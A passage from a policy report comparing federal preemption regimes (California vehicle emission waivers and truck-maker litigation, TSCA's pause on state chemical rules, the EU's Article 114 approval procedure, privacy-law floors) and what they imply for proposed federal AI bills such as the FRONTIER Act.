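- They could meet the federal standards and send CARB their EPA certification.

An emergency rule followed on 2 October. The newer standards had replaced the older ones in California's regulations, which left some doubt about whether the older ones still applied. The emergency rule confirmed that the older standards applied unless a court restored the newer ones, and it let manufacturers certify to the newer ones. California's emergency rules normally last 180 days unless the agency renews them.

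For cars, the older standards were largely those of Advanced Clean Cars I. That program's waivers were among those the EPA sent to Congress in June 2026, so Howell's order also protects the standards California fell back on after losing the newer ones.

CARB warned in its August notice that if a court holds that the resolutions were invalid, it may enforce the newer standards against manufacturers that chose either of the other options, including for vehicles it has already approved. CARB hasn't decided whether it would do so or said what penalties it would seek. At the maximum penalty for uncertified sales, a manufacturer would owe about $49 million for 1,000 trucks.

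Manufacturers therefore have less protection than companies covered by Colorado's AI law, because Colorado's attorney general agreed not to penalize earlier violations. A truck maker that sells federally certified trucks in California has CARB's approval but no promise about later enforcement.

Companies also had a reason to keep following the newer standards voluntarily. On the day Trump signed the resolutions, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered CARB to list the manufacturers that continued to comply. State agencies were to favor those companies in purchasing and incentive programs. California had used its buying power in a similar way in 2019.

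### What the October 2025 injunction granted and refused

On 31 October 2025, Judge Dena Coggins issued a preliminary injunction blocking the partnership but denied the truck makers' other requests.

| What the truck makers wanted blocked | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Truck Partnership | Blocked | CARB had just sued to enforce it |
| Advanced Clean Trucks, Omnibus and Advanced Clean Cars II | Not blocked | Companies could sell federally certified trucks instead |
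| Truck diagnostics rules | Not blocked | They were part of the Omnibus and Advanced Clean Cars II rules |
| 2036 zero-emission requirement and Phase 2 greenhouse gas rule | Not blocked | CARB had said it wouldn't enforce them without a waiver |
| CARB's May 2025 announcement | Not blocked | The August notice had replaced it |
| Governor's executive order | Not blocked | It only directed state agencies toward steps they might take later |

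The truck makers argued that CARB's threat of later enforcement was itself harmful. Coggins thought the threat was too speculative, because a court would first have to find the resolutions invalid, restore the waivers, and apply that decision to trucks the companies had already sold. CARB would also have to choose to seek penalties. Because the companies hadn't shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, she didn't decide whether federal law preempted the rules.

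By giving up enforcement for the time being in its August notice, CARB therefore avoided an injunction against its rules and kept the option of enforcing them later. The decision makes sense under the usual test for injunctions, but it left manufacturers to bear the risk.

CARB lost on the partnership because of its own lawsuit. It had told Coggins that the agreement wasn't harming the companies, since they had already announced they wouldn't follow it. Then, on 27 October, four days before the hearing, CARB sued the same four companies in state court for breach of contract. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California Air Resources Board v. Daimler Truck North America, LLC*, CARB asked the court to order them to carry out the agreement or, failing that, to award damages or cancel the contract.

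Coggins wrote that CARB's argument was now unconvincing. A state court order could force the companies to follow California's standards, so the harm was no longer speculative. The lawsuit also covered the 2036 requirement, for which CARB had never had a waiver. She concluded that CARB was trying to enforce at least one standard that federal law clearly preempted.

CARB still has a reasonable argument, because the manufacturers signed a contract, received concessions in return, and promised to keep their side whatever happened to the waivers. The companies and the Justice Department reply that a state can't use a contract to enforce a standard that Congress has forbidden it to enforce, especially if the companies signed to avoid that same standard. Coggins found only that the companies had raised "serious questions" about preemption, which is a lower bar than showing they would probably win.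 CARB might have done better if it had left the 2036 requirement out of its lawsuit.

The injunction stops CARB from asking the state court to make the companies carry out the agreement. It's less clear whether CARB can still seek damages or cancel the agreement. If a court canceled it, CARB might be able to withdraw its concessions, including the promise of four years' notice.

The order forbids CARB to enforce the partnership and doesn't limit that protection to the four companies that sued, so it should also help signatories such as Cummins and Ford. Because the federal government was a party to this case, an injunction that broad is easier to justify under the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on universal injunctions.

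The injunction appears to be the latest major ruling in the case. The truck makers and the federal government asked for a final judgment on 1 April 2026, and CARB filed its own request on 1 June. CARB argues that the resolutions violate the separation of powers, according to Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*. Coggins may therefore have to decide the same question as Gilliam, and the two judges could disagree. In August 2025 she considered sending the case to his court, but she kept it after the truck makers objected.

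In June, Alston & Bird (2026) counted two pending challenges to the partnership. The U.S. Department of Justice has moved to join the Illinois case as well as the one in California.

### Evidence from sales and product plans

The truck makers kept preparing for California's certification process after Congress canceled the waivers. In statements to the court, International reported spending tens of millions of dollars on development and testing to certify its 2026 models, and Daimler reported internal costs of at least $3.6 million for that model year. International also said an injunction would let it stop some of the engine testing that only California requires.

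These figures come from companies trying to prove they were being harmed, so they may be too high. They suggest that the companies weren't willing to give up the California market while they waited for a ruling, but they don't show how many cleaner trucks the companies built as a result. CARB told Coggins that manufacturers had certified 2025 engines to both the older and the newer nitrogen oxide limits. She declined to accept this as an established fact because the evidence was a spreadsheet with more than 4,000 rows.

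Car makers' plans changed more visibly. General Motors announced in January 2021 that it aimed to sell only zero-emission cars by 2035, the same year as California's deadline. In October 2025 it told investors that it would take a $1.6 billion charge because it expected the end of federal tax credits for buyers and weaker emission rules to slow the growth of electric car sales. The weaker rules include federal rules as well as California's, so the announcement doesn't show how much the canceled waivers mattered.

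Sales figures have the same problem. Zero-emission vehicles made up about 29 percent of new cars sold in California in the third quarter of 2025, a state record but still below the 35 percent that Advanced Clean Cars II would have required for model year 2026. The rule would therefore probably have put pressure on at least some manufacturers. Many buyers were hurrying to use the federal tax credit before it expired on 30 September, and the share fell sharply in the following quarter.

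## Chemical rules and deadlines that decide by default

The EPA has no deadline for deciding on California's emission waivers, but it does have deadlines for reviewing industrial chemicals, and Congress has specified which rule applies if it misses them. The EU has a comparable procedure for member states that want stricter rules than its own.

### How the pause on new state restrictions works

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 and rewrote much of it in 2016. The EPA now designates potentially dangerous chemicals as "high-priority", evaluates their risks and restricts those that pose an unreasonable risk. States had been restricting chemicals themselves for years, and the industry wanted predictable national rules. As a compromise, section 18 of the act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, makes a state's powers over a high-priority chemical depend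 on how far the EPA has got in evaluating and restricting it.

| Stage of the EPA's work | Can a state adopt a new restriction? |
|---|---|
| Before the EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation | Yes |
| From the scope until the EPA publishes the evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever comes first | No, unless it gets a waiver |
| From then until the EPA finds no unreasonable risk, or its own restriction takes effect | Yes |
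| After that | No, for the uses and risks the EPA's decision covers, unless it gets a waiver |

The block during the evaluation is often called pause preemption. It is unusual because it can apply before the EPA has decided anything about the chemical, so companies can keep selling a product that a state wants to ban even though no federal rule covers it.

The EPA has six months from the start of an evaluation to publish the scope, which lists the uses and hazards it will consider. It has three years to finish the evaluation and can extend that by up to six months. The pause can therefore last about three years if the scope is on time, and it ends at the deadline even if the evaluation isn't finished. In their 2022 presentation *Pause or Play?*, industry lawyers Clark and Gotting warned that late evaluations would leave a longer gap before any federal rule displaced state ones.

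Section 18 exempts many older state laws:

- States can keep enforcing restrictions on specific chemicals that they adopted before 22 April 2016.
- They can also take any action under a law that was in effect on 31 August 2003. EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* interprets this to include new regulations under an old law, so California can keep adding chemicals to the list under Proposition 65, its 1986 law on toxic chemicals.
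- A restriction that a state enacted before the EPA published the scope stays in force during the pause, although a later EPA decision can displace it.

The pause also doesn't apply to the first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated under the 2016 law, or to chemicals that manufacturers asked it to evaluate. States can still require companies to report on a chemical if federal law doesn't already require the same information.

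The EPA doesn't rule on whether section 18 preempts a particular state law, so a company has to ask a court.

### What happens if the EPA ignores a waiver request

A state can ask the EPA to exempt a rule from the pause, and the EPA must agree if the request meets either of two tests. Under the first, the rule must not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause companies to violate federal law, and the state's concern must have a basis in peer-reviewed science. Under the second, the state must have enacted or proposed its restriction before the EPA published the scope, or within 18 months after the EPA began considering the chemical for high priority, whichever came first. The second test mostly helps states that had proposed a restriction but not finished it, because the pause doesn't affect restrictions already in place.

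The EPA has 110 days to answer a state's waiver application. If it doesn't, the waiver takes effect automatically 10 days later. If a state applied on 4 January 2027, the EPA would have until 24 April to answer, and without an answer the waiver would take effect on 4 May.

An automatic waiver is in one respect more secure than one the EPA grants, because the act bars courts from reviewing it. Anyone can challenge an EPA decision on a waiver within 60 days in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A manufacturer that opposes the state's rule would therefore prefer that the EPA grant the waiver rather than let it take effect automatically. An EPA that favored the rule could protect it from a lawsuit by doing nothing for 120 days.

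Either kind of waiver lasts only until the EPA publishes its evaluation. If the EPA then blocks state rules permanently, the state needs a different waiver. To get it, the state must show compelling conditions and meet a stricter scientific standard, and the EPA may still refuse. The EPA has 180 days to answer. If it misses that deadline, the waiver is not automatically approved, and the state's rule stays blocked.

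### One flame retardant from 2019 to 2026

The EPA's review of TBBPA, a flame retardant common in electronics, has taken much longer than the statute allows.

| Step | Statutory deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EPA designates TBBPA high-priority and starts the evaluation | 21 March 2020 | 20 December 2019 |
| EPA publishes the scope, and the pause begins | 20 June 2020 | Around the start of September 2020 |
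| EPA publishes the final evaluation | 20 December 2022, or 20 June 2023 with the full extension | Only a draft, on 12 June 2026 |

The designation date comes from JD Supra, and the National Law Review reported that the extended deadlines for TBBPA and similar chemicals passed in June and July 2023. The pause on TBBPA therefore lasted a little under 34 months. The EPA's late scope shortened the pause, which started more than two months late but still ended in June 2023.

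The evaluation was almost three years overdue when the EPA (2026) released its draft. States have now been free to restrict TBBPA for about 41 months, longer than the pause lasted. If the final evaluation finds no unreasonable risk, or the EPA adopts its own restriction, states will lose that freedom for the uses the finding or restriction covers.

Evaluations of chemicals other than TBBPA were also late. In September 2023, Earthjustice, an environmental law group, sued on behalf of several advocacy groups and listed 22 overdue evaluations. That December, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, also sued over late evaluations. On 22 November 2024, a judge approved settlements that set new deadlines, according to *District Court Approves Consent Decrees Establishing Deadlines for Completing TSCA Risk Evaluations* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2024). *EPA agrees to new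 deadlines for overdue chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024) had reported that the last evaluations would be due at the end of 2026.

### What states did during the pause

New York banned TBBPA while the pause was in force. At the end of 2021, its governor signed a law banning certain flame retardants in mattresses, upholstered furniture and the casings of electronic displays. The bill had passed the state senate unanimously and the assembly by 147 votes to 2, according to NRDC's *Governor Signs NY Family and Fire Fighter Protection Act*. Clark and Gotting listed the law among those affected by the pause.

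The American Chemistry Council complained that the bill "potentially conflicts" with TSCA. In *New NY Law Restricts Flame Retardants, Introduces Reporting Requirements*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond wrote that the law might become an early test of the act's preemption rules. No such case appears to have reached a court. One reason may be that the ban wasn't due to start until 1 January 2024, six months after the pause on TBBPA ended, so companies had little to gain from challenging it on preemption grounds.

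It's still unclear whether New York's ban on TBBPA is valid. A state may not "establish" a restriction during the pause, and New York enacted its ban then. A manufacturer could argue that the ban was void from the start and that New York had to pass it again after June 2023. New York could reply that the pause provision, unlike the one on permanent preemption, doesn't forbid states to "continue to enforce" a restriction. The state's argument seems reasonable, but it would let any state avoid the pause by passing a law early and delaying its start date.

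Washington State also kept working on chemicals under federal review. At the end of May 2023, it adopted a rule restricting flame retardants and phthalates, which make plastics flexible. This was about three weeks before the pause on several of these chemicals ended, and the rule took effect on 1 July. *Federal preemption*, in the Washington Administrative Code, covers what happens if a later EPA action preempts one of these restrictions.

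No state appears to have asked the EPA for a waiver of the pause, although records of such requests could be hard to find. New York and Washington had little need for one if their restrictions applied only after the pause. A waiver would have given them more legal certainty, but getting one would have taken up to four months and required them to defend their science to the EPA.

The pause could have encouraged states to regulate other chemicals instead. The 20 chemicals the EPA designated in 2019 did not include PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in products such as nonstick pans and stain-resistant carpets. Many states have restricted PFAS since. But states had strong reasons to do so regardless of the pause, because PFAS had contaminated drinking water in many places.

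Washington's choices don't suggest that it was avoiding chemicals under federal review. The same 2023 rule restricted PFAS in carpets, furnishings and stain treatments, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *WSR 23-12-044* (2023). Toxic-Free Future's *Safer Products for Washington* reports that in November 2024 the state proposed to look next at PFAS in artificial turf and paint, but also at phthalates in cleaning products and flame retardants in insulation.

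The pause also affects few chemicals at a time, out of the tens of thousands in commercial use. The EPA designated 20 as high-priority in 2019 and added five on 18 December 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Plan for Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* (2025). Evaluations of those five are due by December 2027, or June 2028 with extensions.

### Proposals to widen or narrow state power

States have more to lose from a permanent block than from the pause, and how much the block covers depends on how the EPA evaluates a chemical. Under the Biden administration, the EPA decided whether each chemical as a whole posed an unreasonable risk. One dangerous use could lead to a finding against the entire chemical, so the EPA didn't issue the separate findings of safety that would have blocked state rules on the chemical's other uses.

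Clark and Gotting gave an example from before that change. New York had limited 1,4-dioxane, a contaminant in cleaning products, and the EPA had found that it posed no unreasonable risk in uses such as dish soap and laundry detergent. Clark and Gotting considered New York's limits for those products preempted.

In September 2025 the Trump administration proposed returning to separate decisions for each use of a chemical. The Washington State Departments of Ecology and Health (2025) objected that narrower evaluations would miss real dangers. They warned that if the EPA found little or no risk, states might be unable to protect people who were still being harmed. The Environmental Council of the States, an association of state environmental agencies, had unanimously asked the EPA that September to limit its preemption of state authority.

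Congress considered amending the act in 2026. The EPA's power to charge companies fees was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had a reason to reopen the statute. The fees can cover up to a quarter of the program's costs, capped at $25 million a year, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). Losing them could delay evaluations further, which would give states more time to act after each pause.

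A House subcommittee released a draft bill in January and a Senate committee released another in February. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would narrow the uses the EPA has to consider to those that are known, intended or "more likely than not". That could affect states in two ways. An evaluation that ignores less likely uses can't block state rules on them, but it may also underestimate people's total exposure and so clear the remaining uses too easily.

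The environmental group EWG opposed the House draft in *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) because the draft would give the industry new ways to challenge state laws. The Senate draft focuses on approving new chemicals. The law firm Wiley noted in *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) that the Senate draft makes no significant changes to the review of existing chemicals, despite the growing number of state restrictions.

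Neither draft had become law by mid-November. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought Congress might still renew the fees before the end of the year but probably wouldn't make larger changes. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so a bill that limits state power may be harder to pass in 2027.

### When a federal label blocks a lawsuit

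Section 18 limits what states can prohibit, but it leaves injured people free to sue. It explicitly preserves claims that a company failed to warn about a chemical's danger, even if the EPA has found that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk.

The federal pesticide statute, by contrast, overrides state-law claims that Roundup's label should have warned of cancer, the Supreme Court held on 25 June 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. John Durnell blamed the weedkiller for his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because its label carried no cancer warning. The EPA had approved the label without one. Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the Court ruled for Monsanto by 7 votes to 2.

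The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. According to the law firm Dechert, the Court held that the EPA's approval of a label is itself a binding federal requirement, so a jury can't penalize a company for leaving out a warning the EPA didn't require. Judges decide what the statute means, but the EPA's decision on each label now determines whether this kind of claim can succeed.

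Congress had written no similar clause for prescription drugs, which helps explain why the patient in *Wyeth v. Levine* kept her award. The wording of a future AI statute could matter just as much. If Congress copied the pesticide clause and had an agency approve developers' safety warnings, that approval might block lawsuits over missing warnings, whereas people could still sue if Congress copied section 18's savings clause.

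### Sweden's three-year wait for an answer

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU adopt common rules for its single market. A member state that wants to apply a stricter rule afterwards needs the European Commission's approval.

Paragraph 4 lets a state keep existing rules on grounds such as health, public security or the environment. Paragraph 5 covers new rules and is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the EU acted. Under paragraph 6, the Commission has six months to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the state's rule counts as approved. The Commission can extend the deadline by up to six months if the case is complex and there is no danger to human health.

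Article 114 is one of the legal bases for the EU AI Act, so a member state could use these provisions to ask for a stricter AI rule. However, a new rule on catastrophic risks from AI models would probably fail paragraph 5's tests.

The earlier version of the treaty lacked the deadline, and the prosecution of Antoine Kortas, a Swedish shopkeeper, shows what happened without it. According to the European Court of Justice in *Kortas (Approximation of laws)* (1999), he had sold German sweets containing E 124, a red food coloring. Sweden banned E 124 in sweets because it could cause allergic reactions such as hives and asthma. An EU directive allowed up to 50 milligrams per kilogram, and member states had to comply by the end of 1995.

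Sweden asked the Commission on 5 November 1995 for permission to keep its ban, though the European Commission (1999) dated the letter a month later. The Commission still hadn't answered when the Swedish court sent the case to the Court of Justice in 1997.

Kortas argued that the directive overrode the Swedish ban. He had sold the sweets before the 1995 deadline, but Swedish criminal law gives a defendant the benefit of a milder law in force by the time of judgment. The prosecutor replied that the Commission's long silence should count as permission for Sweden. Five governments, including Sweden's, supported some version of this argument. Sweden and Austria suggested two months as a guide to a reasonable time limit, and the Netherlands suggested six.

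The European Commission refused Sweden's request in its *Commission Decision of 21 December 1998 on the national provisions* (1998), more than three years after Sweden had asked. On 1 June 1999, the Court of Justice found that the Commission had failed to act with due diligence, but held that the delay didn't suspend the directive. Sweden could have sued the Commission for failing to act and asked for interim relief. Until the Commission approved its stricter rule, Sweden couldn't enforce that rule against anyone who relied on the directive.

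In October 1997, while the case was pending, member states signed the Treaty of Amsterdam, which added the six-month deadline. The Court reasoned that governments wouldn't have needed to add a time limit if the old text had already contained one. Under the new text, Sweden's ban would have counted as approved on 5 May 1996.

The deadline covers only the Commission's decision. A state that disagrees with a refusal has to go to court, which can take years. Denmark took about three years to win its case over its strict limits on nitrites, which are used to preserve meat. In *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003), the European Court of Justice accepted that a state may judge a health risk to be greater than the EU's legislators did. But it held that the Commission needn't consult the state again before refusing, partly because long exchanges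 would defeat the purpose of a fast procedure.

### Who bears the cost of a late decision

The chemical and EU procedures give silence very different effects.

| Procedure | Decider's deadline | Effect of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA evaluation | 3 years, or 3.5 with an extension | The pause ends and states can act |
| TSCA waiver of the pause | 110 days | The state gets its waiver 10 days later |
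| TSCA waiver of permanent preemption | 180 days | The state's rule stays blocked |
| EU approval before May 1999 | None | The EU rule applies |
| EU approval under Article 114 | 6 months, or up to 12 in some cases | The state's rule counts as approved |

If nothing happens when a decider misses a deadline, delay benefits whoever prefers the existing rule. Companies that sold food containing E 124 benefited from every month the Commission ignored Sweden. Sweden, already hurt by the delay, had to take on the further burden of a lawsuit to get a remedy.

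Deemed approval puts pressure on the decider instead. If the Commission thinks a national rule is unjustified, it has to explain why within the deadline or accept the rule. But a bad rule can survive because nobody examined it in time. Sweden's ban would have gained approval in 1996 under the new text, although the Commission later concluded it wasn't justified. A short deadline may also encourage an overworked authority to refuse requests it hasn't properly considered.

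Under the TSCA pause, manufacturers gain for up to three years if the EPA works slowly, because states can't adopt new restrictions. Once the deadline passes, states can act, so manufacturers have a reason to want the evaluation finished. Similarly, under a fixed freeze on state AI laws, such as the proposed three-year one, companies that prefer no regulation would gain from delay in Congress until the freeze expired.

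The American Chemistry Council's lawsuit fits this pattern, since the council sued six months after the pause on the 2019 chemicals had ended. But one of its panels had requested two of the overdue evaluations on ExxonMobil's behalf, so the council also had a simpler reason to sue.

The EPA itself faced few consequences for missing its deadlines until it was under a court order. *EPA rushes to finish 6 chemical reviews by year's end* (Borst, 2025) reports that the head of the agency's chemicals office told the court six evaluations were on track for 31 December 2025, the date in the settlement. By then they were about two and a half years past the statutory deadline.

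## Federal AI bills, and who judges whether a state law is stricter

The chemical statute sets out when a state may act and what happens if the EPA is late. The AI bills in Congress mostly rely on a sentence or two to define which state laws would survive. Between 2025 and late 2026, the leading House proposal changed from a ban on nearly all state AI laws to a floor that would let stricter state laws stand. Congress has passed none of these bills.

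### From a moratorium to a three-year bar

The broadest proposal was the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept only laws that made AI easier to build or use.

Supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but can't include provisions unrelated to the budget. To get around that restriction, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants, according to *The moratorium fight continues* in the AI newsletter Transformer. Negotiators later shortened it from ten years to five, but the Senate removed it anyway. Five months later, President Trump's executive order targeted the same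 grants.

Unlike the moratorium, the Great American AI Act offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described this as turning the leading state laws into nationwide standards. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

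The draft defined "development" as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning the model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to look at what a state law did, not how its drafters described it. He relied partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In that case, the Supreme Court held that California couldn't ban the sale of meat from animals that were unable to walk, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses and federal law barred states from adding their own slaughterhouse rules. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't save a rule about training by rewriting it as a condition for offering the finished model.

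On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock's list included California's law on disclosing training data, Colorado's new act, and a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about state laws on children's chatbots, because a company might have to change how it trained the model to comply.

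### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would permanently bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Its savings clauses let states keep:

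- generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers
- rules for the businesses and people who use AI, if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release
- laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the sponsors were targeting "closely related" statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock had said he would accept a similar trade, in which federal rules on frontier safety replace only state rules on the same subject.

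The bill's wording doesn't quite match that aim, because "new" is ambiguous. If it means only duties that a state adopts after the federal act passes, SB 53 would survive, which the sponsors clearly didn't intend. If it means any duty that goes beyond the federal act, a state could arguably keep a rule that repeats the federal one and enforce it with its own penalties.

The preemption also protects more companies than the bill would regulate. The federal duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the preemption section defines a developer without any size limit. The incident-reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model. If a state required a small company to report failures of the AI that steers its warehouse robots, a court might block that requirement even though no federal reporting rule applied to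 the company.

The bar would apply from the day the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety plan and arrange a federal audit. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its own safety-plan requirement that day, while the federal requirement might not apply until 1 March 2028. Congress could close this gap by delaying the bar until the federal duties start.

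The bill names nobody to decide whether it bars a particular state law, so the courts would decide. It is much more specific about disputes between developers and the federal government. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The suspension would stay in force throughout.

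The federal act would let states help enforce its rules but not set them. A state attorney general who opted in would receive developers' reports and could sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### Bills that would leave stricter state laws in place

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws and were drafting a bill that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

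On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the bar with what she calls "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. The July bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce a new one.

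Earlier AI bills had also included floors. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would have preempted some state rules while explicitly allowing states to give greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) noted that the draft's savings clause might also leave plenty of room for state consumer protection laws, although the draft's stated goal was a single federal rulebook.

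Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared Trahan's revision with two other recent proposals and found that none of the three would override stronger state laws. One of the others, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The other, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on the same day as Trahan's, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

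| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal rules it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocks nearly all laws that restrict AI, for ten years and later five | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocks laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocks new obligations on developers in three areas, permanently | Much the same, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
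| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Displaces only less protective laws | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger laws in place | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Leaves stronger laws in place | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models cause to third parties |

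### The case for one rulebook, and the states' reply

A floor doesn't give companies a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has campaigned for a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

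CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects because companies would adopt AI faster, so more than 90 percent of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the value of replacing three similar laws on frontier models.

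The general argument for uniformity doesn't depend on that number. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a patchwork of state rules had been costly and confusing for other digital technologies, and that a federal AI framework could help consumers and industry only if it preempted state laws. Some Democrats agree at least in part. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the July bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

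The complaint about 50 different laws is fair for AI law as a whole. On catastrophic risk, however, frontier developers face only three laws, and one compliance program can satisfy them all. Companies that sell hiring tools or chatbots face much more varied rules, but the July bill would have left many of the rules they complain about in place.

State officials have mainly objected to losing their laws before Congress has replaced them. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the moratorium for this reason. The later bills partly address the objection because they contain federal duties, but states can still argue that those duties will become outdated. As Bullock pointed out, state AI laws have been far easier to pass than federal ones. A ceiling enacted in 2026 could therefore stay in place for years while models became more capable and more dangerous.

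He also thinks that the federal government would regulate frontier developers better than any state could. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency with power to license auditors could prevent this. That is a good argument for a federal audit requirement, but Congress could add one without stopping states from having their own.

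### Financial privacy, where an agency makes the comparison

When a federal law sets a floor, someone has to compare state laws with it. Congress and federal regulators have handled this differently for financial and health privacy.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets a bank share a customer's financial information with outside companies unless the customer opts out. Under 15 U.S.C. 6807, it displaces only "inconsistent" state laws. A state law isn't inconsistent if it protects people more than the Act does, "as determined by" a federal agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made these decisions until 2011, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over. Any interested party can petition for a decision, and the agency can also act on its own. The statute sets no deadline and doesn't specify which law applies while a petition is pending.

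North Dakota's banking commissioner filed one of the first petitions. The state's law required banks to get a customer's consent before sharing information, which is usually stricter than letting the customer opt out. In June 2001 the FTC answered that the state law wasn't inconsistent with the federal act, because a bank could obey both, and so the FTC didn't need to decide which law gave greater protection. Connecticut's banking commissioner got a similar answer in 2002.

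This approach let the agency avoid a difficult comparison, but it left little guidance on what "greater protection" means. The bureau doesn't appear to have issued any decisions under this section since it took over.

The favorable answer didn't keep North Dakota's law in place either. Legislators had voted that spring to replace the consent requirement with the federal opt-out rule, partly because banks wanted uniformity. Voters restored the consent requirement in a June 2002 referendum, with about 73 percent in favor.

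A federal statute that allows stricter state laws also doesn't protect them from other federal statutes. In 2003 California passed a financial privacy law that included a rule letting customers stop a bank from sharing their information with its affiliates. Gramm-Leach-Bliley would have allowed the whole law, but banks sued in 2004 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which bars state rules on some sharing between affiliates. The affiliate rule took effect that July. After the Ninth Circuit sided with the banks in 2005, a trial judge blocked the rule entirely, and in 2008 the appeals court revived the part that covered information outside the credit reporting statute. Banks had to deal with three versions of the rule in just over four years.

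An AI floor could have the same weakness. If the FTC adopted a valid, binding rule that preempted certain state AI laws, a clause protecting stricter state laws only from preemption under "this Act" wouldn't protect them from the rule. Congress would have to say in the statute that the floor applies despite other federal laws.

### Health privacy, where courts apply a definition

The federal health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) define in advance how to compare state and federal requirements. They override a "contrary" state law, meaning one that makes it impossible to comply with both state and federal requirements or that obstructs the purpose of the federal law. But a contrary state privacy law still applies if it is "more stringent" than the corresponding federal rule.

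The definition in 45 CFR 160.202 has six tests, and a state law needs to meet only one. For instance, it can prohibit a disclosure that the federal rules allow, give patients greater access to their own records, or require more detailed record-keeping. The last test covers any other rule that gives the patient greater privacy protection.

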